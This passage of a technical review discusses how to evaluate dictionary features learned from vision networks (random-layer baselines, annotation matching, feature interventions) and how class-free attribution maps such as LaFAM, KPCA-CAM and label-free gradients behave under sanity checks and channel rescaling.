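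Training can change a layer and still leave its R² close to that of a random layer, apparently because opposite effects cancel out. Spiridonov and colleagues copied single properties of the trained weights to random ones. Copying the singular vectors, which describe the input patterns that the layer responds to and the combinations of output channels that they activate, raised R² in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying the relative strengths of the patterns lowered it in all 13, and so did matching how often each channel was active. In ResNet-50, the three changes were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall difference between trained and random layers was only −0.003.

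The effect of the singular vectors fits the earlier finding that trained first-layer kernels align with the directions in which image patches vary. A layer that responds most strongly to the main patterns in its input should preserve more of that input. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

For dictionary learning, the comparison suggests caution with any score based on how much information the activations contain. A dictionary may reconstruct a random layer's activations well, and those activations may preserve most of the image patch, so neither result would show that a layer had learned anything.

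### Annotations as the examiner

Annotations can test a dictionary without influencing how it is learned. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on ImageNet activations from DINOv3, a newer vision transformer. For each annotated class in ADE20K, they then looked for the single feature that best predicted which image patches contained that class.

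In the table, average precision is 1 when a feature ranks every patch with the class above every patch without it. A class counts as covered if its best feature has an average precision of at least 0.3. Purity is the share of a feature's 16 most activating patches that contain the class. Semi-NMF is a version of non-negative matrix factorisation that allows negative numbers in the directions.

| Method | Mean average precision | Classes covered | Purity |
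|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |

The sparse autoencoder clearly matches more classes than the older methods. K-means has higher purity, presumably because its clusters capture the clearest examples of a class and miss most of the others. Some of the autoencoder's advantage over principal component analysis may come from size, since it had 16,384 directions and principal component analysis had 256. Size cannot explain the advantage over K-means, which also had 16,384 clusters. The annotations had some influence before the final scoring, because Beattie and colleagues used ADE20K's training labels to select the best layer and autoencoder.

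A dictionary that matches annotations better does not necessarily reconstruct activations better. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns nested dictionaries so that its first features are general, covered 40.5% of the classes but left 59% of the variance in the ImageNet activations unexplained, compared with 17% for the ordinary autoencoder. A researcher who wants features that are easy to name may therefore choose a dictionary that omits much of what the layer represents.

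Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, add two checks. They studied dictionaries for DINOv2 and CLIP, an image-text model. For each annotated attribute, they searched for a small group of features such that at least one is active in most images with the attribute and none is active in most of the others. They scored the match with

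F₁ = 2 × correct / (predicted + actual)

Suppose 100 images show a striped belly and a feature is active in 80 images, 40 of them correctly. Its F₁ is 80/180, or 0.44. Adding a feature that is active in 40 other images, 30 of them correctly, raises the score to 140/220, or 0.64. Adding features works when a dictionary divides an attribute into separate cases, but it would not recover "striped belly" from one feature for stripes and another for bellies, because the attribute requires both at once.

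A larger dictionary offers more chances for an accidental match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also use pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a solid belly and the same bird with a striped one. A group of features that represents striped bellies should become active when the stripes appear, while a group that only responds to something that usually accompanies them should not.

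Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to the changed attributes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Of the measures they tested, only their own two reliably separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. These findings qualify the result on ADE20K, where a high score shows that a feature and a class occur in the same places but not that changing the class would change the feature.

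*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures of interpretability on three vision transformers. Its own measure uses captions for small parts of each image. A language model infers from the captions what a feature responds to, then uses that description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, and a user study supported it. This score did not correlate with the established measures, nor did those correlate with each other. How interpretable a dictionary appears may therefore depend on the measure used.

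Learning a dictionary requires no vocabulary, but all three evaluations depend on words that people or models already use, so a genuine feature without a name receives a low score. Li named a feature after an object category in COCO, a collection of annotated photographs, if that category covered at least half of the feature's activity on two separate sets of images. In the setting with the highest pass rate, 50 of the 640 sampled features received a name, while 368 passed the removal test in all four other dictionaries. At least 318 features were therefore reproducible but had no name. COCO annotates whole objects, so features for textures, parts or positions had little chance of a match.

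Low annotation scores are therefore hard to interpret. High scores are more informative, provided an untrained dictionary of the same size scores much lower. Scores for individual attributes can also show that a dictionary lacks a feature a researcher needs, such as one for a medical sign in a scan, but they cannot show whether the features it does have are real.

### Interventions that need no names

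Li's removal test avoids the vocabulary problem because it compares changes in the network's output. It can show that two dictionaries contain features with the same effect, but not what those features respond to. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tried to make the effect visible by changing one feature in a vision transformer and using a separately trained decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image.

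If h is the activation vector of an image patch, z_k is the coefficient of feature k and w_k is its direction, the altered vector is

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

A γ of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. Adding only this difference to the original vector prevents the dictionary's reconstruction errors from affecting the result. The method can separate features that are active in the same places. In one example, two features had almost the same top-activating images, but changing one altered whether a pattern was present and changing the other altered its density.

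Gu and colleagues also devised a score that doesn't require naming the feature. They gave a vision-language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, example images for a feature and had it predict which of two new images activated the feature more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy for DINOv3 in per cent. "Low" examples are images that activate the feature weakly.

| Evidence shown | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
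|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top examples and altered images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and low examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top and low examples and altered images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Top examples worked better than a written description in every case, so a name or sentence loses some of what images can convey about a feature. Altered images helped slightly on the three specialised collections and reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Many of these differences are close to the likely sampling error, since the standard error of each figure is about 0.65 points if it comes from 1,000 features with five image pairs each. Low examples helped more than altered images and are much easier to obtain.

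The score still depends partly on annotations, because Gu and colleagues used boxes around the objects to exclude features that were often active in the background. These boxes came from labels or from a detector given the category name. The results therefore apply mainly to features of objects. The decoder can also add details that the feature does not encode, as the image generator linked to ResNet-50 could. Predicting activations on natural images helps guard against this, since an added detail should make the predictions worse.

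### How much applies to convolutional networks

Of these tests, only the comparison of trained and random layers focuses on convolutional networks. Fel and colleagues included ConvNeXt when they compared how well different methods reconstruct activations, but their stability figure of 0.5 is for DINOv2. The tests with removal, annotation scores and altered images used vision transformers, and those with partly random dictionaries used language models.

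The theoretical limit applies to activations from any kind of network. Paulo and Belrose's explanation for the differences between runs is also general: training an autoencoder has many possible end points, and the starting weights affect which one it reaches. The percentages are harder to apply to other networks, since even within DINOv2 the pass rate ranged from 11.9% to 69.9% depending on the layer and dictionary size.

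Many convolutional layers produce no negative activations, so researchers can use ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation. Transformer activations usually include negative values, so Fel and colleagues had to use modified versions. They found these methods more stable than sparse autoencoders but less accurate at reconstruction. For a network such as ResNet-50, factorisation may therefore be the safer choice when a researcher wants features that recur, while a sparse autoencoder may be better when accurate reconstruction matters more.

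Li's test would be fairly easy to run on such a network, since it needs only a few thousand images and several dictionaries for the same layer. Repeating it on a copy of the network with random weights would show whether features recur because the network learned them or because of the images and the architecture.

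## Attribution maps without a class

A dictionary describes what a layer's activations contain, but an analyst may also want to know which parts of the image produced them. An attribution map is a heat map that scores each part of an input by how much it contributes to something the network computes, which in most methods is the score of a single class.

The simplest map is the gradient of the class score S_c, written ∂S_c/∂x_i, which measures how much the score would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for convolutional networks, works with the channels A_k of the last convolutional layer instead:

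α_k = (1/Z) Σ_(i,j) ∂S_c/∂A_k,ij

map_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k,ij)

Z is the number of image positions. A channel has a large positive weight α_k if raising its activations would raise the class score, and the map shows where such channels are active.

Both calculations require a choice of class c. Suppose a network computes dog = 2p − q and sofa = 2q − p from two pixels, p and q. Making p brighter raises the dog score and lowers the sofa score, so the importance of p depends on which score we explain. With a classifier, the analyst can choose the class with the highest score without needing a human label. But an encoder trained without labels has no class scores. Its output may be 2,048 numbers with no known meanings. The intermediate layers of a classifier present the same problem.

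### Similarity to the image's own representation

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) starts with a classifier and supposes that nobody has chosen a class to explain. One could make a map for every class and add them up, weighting each by the class's predicted probability, but with 1,000 classes this takes a lot of computation. Many attribution methods are linear, meaning that the map for a weighted sum of outputs equals the weighted sum of their maps. With these methods, one can combine the outputs first and make a single map.

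The same shortcut works for a representation f(x) with components f_j(x). Keep the image x fixed and define, for any other image x′,

g(x′) = f(x) · f(x′) = Σ_j f_j(x) f_j(x′)

This is a single number that measures how similar the representation of x′ is to that of x. If a_i(h, x) is the importance of pixel i for an output h, linearity gives

a_i(g, x) = Σ_j f_j(x) a_i(f_j, x)

The values f_j(x) act as constant weights because x is fixed. Inactive components drop out, and strongly active ones count most.

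With the gradient method, the score of pixel i is Σ_j f_j(x) ∂f_j/∂x_i, which is half the gradient of the squared length of f(x). A pixel therefore scores highly if changing it makes the representation longer or shorter. If f(x) is (3, 0), a pixel that affects only the second component scores zero, even though changing it would change the representation's direction.

Some attribution methods produce scores that add up to the output they explain, minus a baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that with these methods, the label-free scores add up to the squared length of f(x), minus a baseline. They also prove that rotating the representation leaves the map unchanged, because rotations preserve dot products. The map therefore describes the representation as a whole and not its individual channels, unlike the concept matches in Network Dissection, which change under a random rotation.

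Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the approach on an autoencoder for handwritten digits, an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings, and a ResNet-18 trained without labels on CIFAR-10. Replacing the highest-scoring pixels or time steps with baseline values moved the representation significantly further than replacing random ones. The version that used integrated gradients did best in all three cases. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs.

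Random pixel selection is an easy control to beat, especially for digits. Most of a digit image is blank, so a program that only found the pen strokes would probably also do better than random selection.

They then compared maps from four encoders for handwritten digits. Three were from autoencoders trained to copy images, remove noise or fill in missing parts, and the fourth was from a classifier. The autoencoders' maps had correlations of 0.31 to 0.39 with each other and 0.32 to 0.44 with the classifier's maps. Training with labels therefore changed the maps about as much as switching between label-free tasks did. No two encoders were trained on the same task, so the comparison doesn't show how much the maps from two such encoders would differ.

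### Averaging the activation maps

Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, use a simpler calculation without gradients. Their Label-free Activation Map averages all K channels of a convolutional layer at each position:

Ā_ij = (1/K) Σ_k A_k,ij

map = Up(N(Ā))

N rescales the averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and Up enlarges the result to the size of the image. With two channels, the activations (4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0) at three positions have averages of 2, 1 and 0, which N rescales to 1, 0.5 and 0. Apart from the rescaling, Grad-CAM would produce the same map if every channel had the same positive weight.

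Karjauv and Albayrak compared LaFAM with Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 trained with labels, and with RELAX on two ResNet-50 networks trained without labels, SimCLR and SwAV. RELAX masks random parts of the image and weights each mask by how similar the masked image's representation is to that of the original image.

In the table, "peak" is the percentage of images in which the map's highest point lies on the annotated object, and "mass" is the percentage of the map's total score that lies on the object. ImageNet-S is a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects.

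| Network | Map | Peak, ImageNet-S | Mass, ImageNet-S | Peak, Pascal | Mass, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | Grad-CAM | 94.0 | 50.3 | 90.8 | 40.4 |
| Trained with labels | LaFAM | 90.7 | 45.9 | 91.2 | 37.1 |
| SimCLR | RELAX | 88.3 | 46.2 | 91.6 | 38.0 |
| SimCLR | LaFAM | 92.1 | 53.3 | 94.7 | 45.7 |
| SwAV | RELAX | 85.5 | 43.0 | 82.7 | 34.2 |
| SwAV | LaFAM | 89.9 | 50.1 | 93.6 | 42.2 |

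LaFAM scored higher than RELAX on all six measures, for both networks and both image collections. RELAX used only 2,048 coarse masks, and Karjauv and Albayrak acknowledge that more and finer masks would improve it but require more computation. On the network trained with labels, LaFAM was somewhat worse than Grad-CAM on ImageNet-S and close to it on Pascal.

These scores measure how well a map covers the annotated object, not whether it shows what the network used. Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, so a fixed bright spot in the middle of every image might score well. Comparing LaFAM with such a spot, and with the same average from an untrained network, would show how much of LaFAM's accuracy depends on what the network learned.

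### When a strong response does not affect the decision

LaFAM ignores everything after the chosen layer. If a channel responds strongly to grass but the next layer gives that channel a weight of zero, the grass will be bright on the map even though it has no effect on the output.

Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues (2024), in *KPCA-CAM*, provide evidence on how often this matters. They tested two other maps that use activations without a class. Eigen-CAM reduces the activation vector at each position to its value along the first principal component. KPCA-CAM does the same after a nonlinear transformation. (The "kernel" in its name, kernel principal component analysis, is a similarity function and has nothing to do with convolution kernels.)

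Karmani and colleagues drew a box around the bright region of each map and counted the object as located if the box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box. They also blurred the quarter of the image that the map marked as most important and measured how much the network's confidence in its original prediction fell.

| Map | Uses a class | Located, ResNet-50 (%) | Confidence lost, ResNet-50 | Located, DenseNet-161 (%) | Confidence lost, DenseNet-161 |
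|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 69.5 | 46.8 | 61.5 | 37.1 |
| Layer-CAM | Yes | 69.2 | 46.2 | 66.2 | 36.9 |
| Eigen-CAM | No | 55.1 | 44.2 | 39.8 | 33.7 |
| KPCA-CAM (sigmoid version) | No | 72.4 | 44.2 | 69.3 | 32.3 |

KPCA-CAM located objects best, but blurring the regions it selected reduced confidence less than blurring those selected by the class-based maps. Eigen-CAM located far fewer objects than KPCA-CAM, yet blurring its regions had almost the same effect on ResNet-50's confidence. Locating an object is evidently a different task from finding what the decision depends on. But the confidence gaps between the methods are only a few points, and they nearly disappear on VGG-16. In ordinary photographs, the strongly activated regions usually affect the decision.

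Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that if the lower layers do not respond to part of the input, higher layers cannot respond to it either. For example images in VGG-16, they attributed the sum of the activations at layer 12 to the pixels and compared the result with a map for the true class. Uniform areas such as a lake or grass had little relevance in both maps.

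A class-free attribution map is better at ruling regions out than at showing that they matter. LaFAM is weaker even at ruling them out, because low activation is not the same as no response. A dark patch may matter because it keeps a channel inactive.

A more direct approach is to look for pixels that are enough to preserve the network's output. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, learn a mask that keeps some pixels and replaces the rest with a mixture of a blurred copy and a distorted copy of the same image. The training objective is

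loss = average of ‖q(masked image) − q(x)‖² + λα

where q is the output to preserve, α limits how much of the image stays visible, and λ sets how strongly the method favours small masks. The average is over small random changes to the masked image, such as shifts and changes of colour. Here q can be a class probability, but it can also be a whole representation, in which case the method needs no class.

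Trędowicz and colleagues applied the method to vision transformers and to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. For the same image, the mask that preserved a class probability differed from the mask that preserved a representation. Different architectures also often needed different regions. Both results are evidence against treating any one map as "the important part of the image".

Preserving a representation doesn't show that a later decision uses all of it. The replaced areas also keep some information, because both replacements come from the original image. If a photograph shows two similar dogs, either one might be enough, so a region outside the mask may still matter.

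### Several objects in one map

In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, a class-free map may highlight both objects without showing which features respond to each. Karjauv and Albayrak consider highlighting both an advantage over Grad-CAM, which usually highlights only the object that matches the chosen class. They illustrate this advantage with pictures of two objects, but their scores do not measure it because they discarded all images annotated with more than one class.

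The LaFAM paper also shows photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, in which LaFAM highlighted the correct object and Grad-CAM highlighted another. The paper counts this against Grad-CAM, but an analyst who wants to know why the network made the mistake may prefer Grad-CAM's map, since the other object may have raised the wrong class's score. LaFAM's map is more useful for checking whether the network responded to the correct object at all.

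One solution is to use class-free maps only where merging can do little harm. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), a study of vision transformers, justifies its class-free map by noting that each of its bird photographs contains a single labelled object. It also uses a class-specific map.

Another solution is to attribute one part of the representation at a time. If d is a direction from a learned dictionary, d · f(x′) is a single number, so any attribution method works on it without a class. In the dog-and-sofa photograph, a direction for fur and a direction for cushions might give separate maps.

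But separate maps are not always easier to read. Crabbé and van der Schaar made a map for each unit of autoencoders designed so that each unit would encode one property, such as the position or size of a shape. Across the autoencoders trained on simple shapes, the maps tended to be more similar when training pushed harder to separate the properties (a rank correlation of 0.43). On handwritten digits, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction (−0.15). A shape's position and size can both be read from its edges, so two units can depend on the same pixels but encode different properties, and an attribution map shows only where those pixels are.

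### Maps that survive random weights

A map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when all the weights were random.

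Integrated gradients fell in between. In a photograph of a bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores changed almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image can remain visible in the map whatever the gradients are. Integrated gradients did best in Crabbé and van der Schaar's tests, which used trained encoders.

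Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines with a network that has one kernel, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. For a single row of pixels, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the kernel (−1, 0, 1), the responses are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and only the two positive ones affect the total. The gradient with respect to the six pixels is (0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0), which marks the edge. Most other kernels would mark it too, because the pattern of active and inactive responses is the same around every position in a flat region and changes at an edge. A map of edges is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to find objects.

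A second test used networks trained on randomly permuted labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. This test is hard to interpret for class-free maps of early layers. First-layer kernels come out similar with true and random labels, so even an accurate map of that layer may hardly change.

Later studies disagree about what the tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that maps changed under random weights if the method left the gradients unmodified. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) showed that the result depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld built images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained networks to recognise only one of them. For the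 trained network, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object. Its map for a random network was visibly different, so it passed the test.

Binder and colleagues further object that random noise does very well on the test because two noise maps are never alike, so a large change can mean that a method is noisy. They also show that strongly activated regions tend to stay important when the layers above them become random. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed into a unit, and the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. If the weights are random and the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total has only about a 3% chance of being at least as large. An accurate map should therefore keep highlighting the strong group. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether random weights affect a map at all, but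 should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

If LaFAM averages the activations of the last convolutional layer, randomising only the layers above it cannot change the map, because the calculation doesn't use them. This is acceptable for a map of the representation, but it would be a fault in an explanation of the decision. A fair test of LaFAM has to randomise the layers that produce the activations.

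Some class-free methods have been through versions of the test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* explains the distance between the representations of two inputs.

In one example with a bee and a fly, this 2025 paper reports correlations of −0.18 to 0.30 between the original map and those made after randomising layers in sequence. Randomising the four layers separately gave correlations of about 0.1 for three of them and 0.92 for the other, so the map hardly depended on that layer's weights.

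Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, used a quicker version of the test, which *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) writes as

score = (C_random − C_trained) / C_trained

C is the complexity of a map, which is low if the map is concentrated in a few places. If the complexity is 5 for the trained network and 6 for a random one, the score is 0.2. The idea is that a trained network should give more focused maps. But two maps can be equally focused on different places, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the weights had no effect.

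Wickstrøm and colleagues applied this score to estimates of how uncertain a map is, not to the maps themselves. Their method makes ten RELAX maps, records how often each pixel counts as important, and treats pixels near 50% as the most uncertain. With ResNet-50 on Pascal images, its uncertainty estimates scored 0.48. Those from RELAX scored −0.08, and those from three methods adapted with Crabbé and van der Schaar's formula scored between −0.16 and −0.23. The negative scores show a problem with those uncertainty estimates, but they don't show whether the maps would pass.

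### The scale of the channels

Class-free maps also depend on how large each channel's activations are, and a network can change this without changing its output. The following arithmetic is a made-up illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Let f(x) = (x₁, x₂) and take the input (1, 1). Then

g(x′) = 1·x₁′ + 1·x₂′

and both inputs are equally important. Now multiply the first channel by 10 and divide the weight that the next layer applies to it by 10. The network's output is the same for every input, but the representation is (10x₁, x₂), and

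g(x′) = 10·10x₁′ + 1·x₂′ = 100x₁′ + x₂′

The first input now appears 100 times as important as the second, because the factor of 10 enters through both f(x) and f(x′). In LaFAM it enters only once, so the ratio of the map's value where only the first channel is active to its value where only the second is active would go from 1:1 to 10:1. Grad-CAM would not change, because the gradient α_k becomes ten times smaller as the activation becomes ten times larger.

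Crabbé and van der Schaar's proof does not rule this out, because it covers only changes that preserve dot products, such as rotations, and stretching one channel does not preserve them.

Training makes extreme cases less likely. Weight decay, for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights. An incoming and an outgoing weight of 1 give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while weights of 10 and 0.1 have the same product but give a penalty of 100.01. Even so, a balanced scale does not measure how much a channel affects the output.

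An analyst can remove the effect by dividing each channel by its standard deviation over a set of probe images. In the example, this restores the 1:1 ratio if the two inputs vary equally. But the map then depends on the probe images, and a channel that barely varies has as much influence as one that varies a lot. The map is also no longer independent of rotations. Using f(x)ᵀC⁻¹f(x′) instead, where C is the covariance of the activations, makes the map independent of both scaling and rotation, but it amplifies directions that may contain mostly noise.

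The objection is weaker for the final output of an encoder trained without labels. If people compare these outputs directly to find similar images, multiplying a channel by 10 changes which images count as similar, because no later weight compensates for it. The channel's scale is then part of what the network does.
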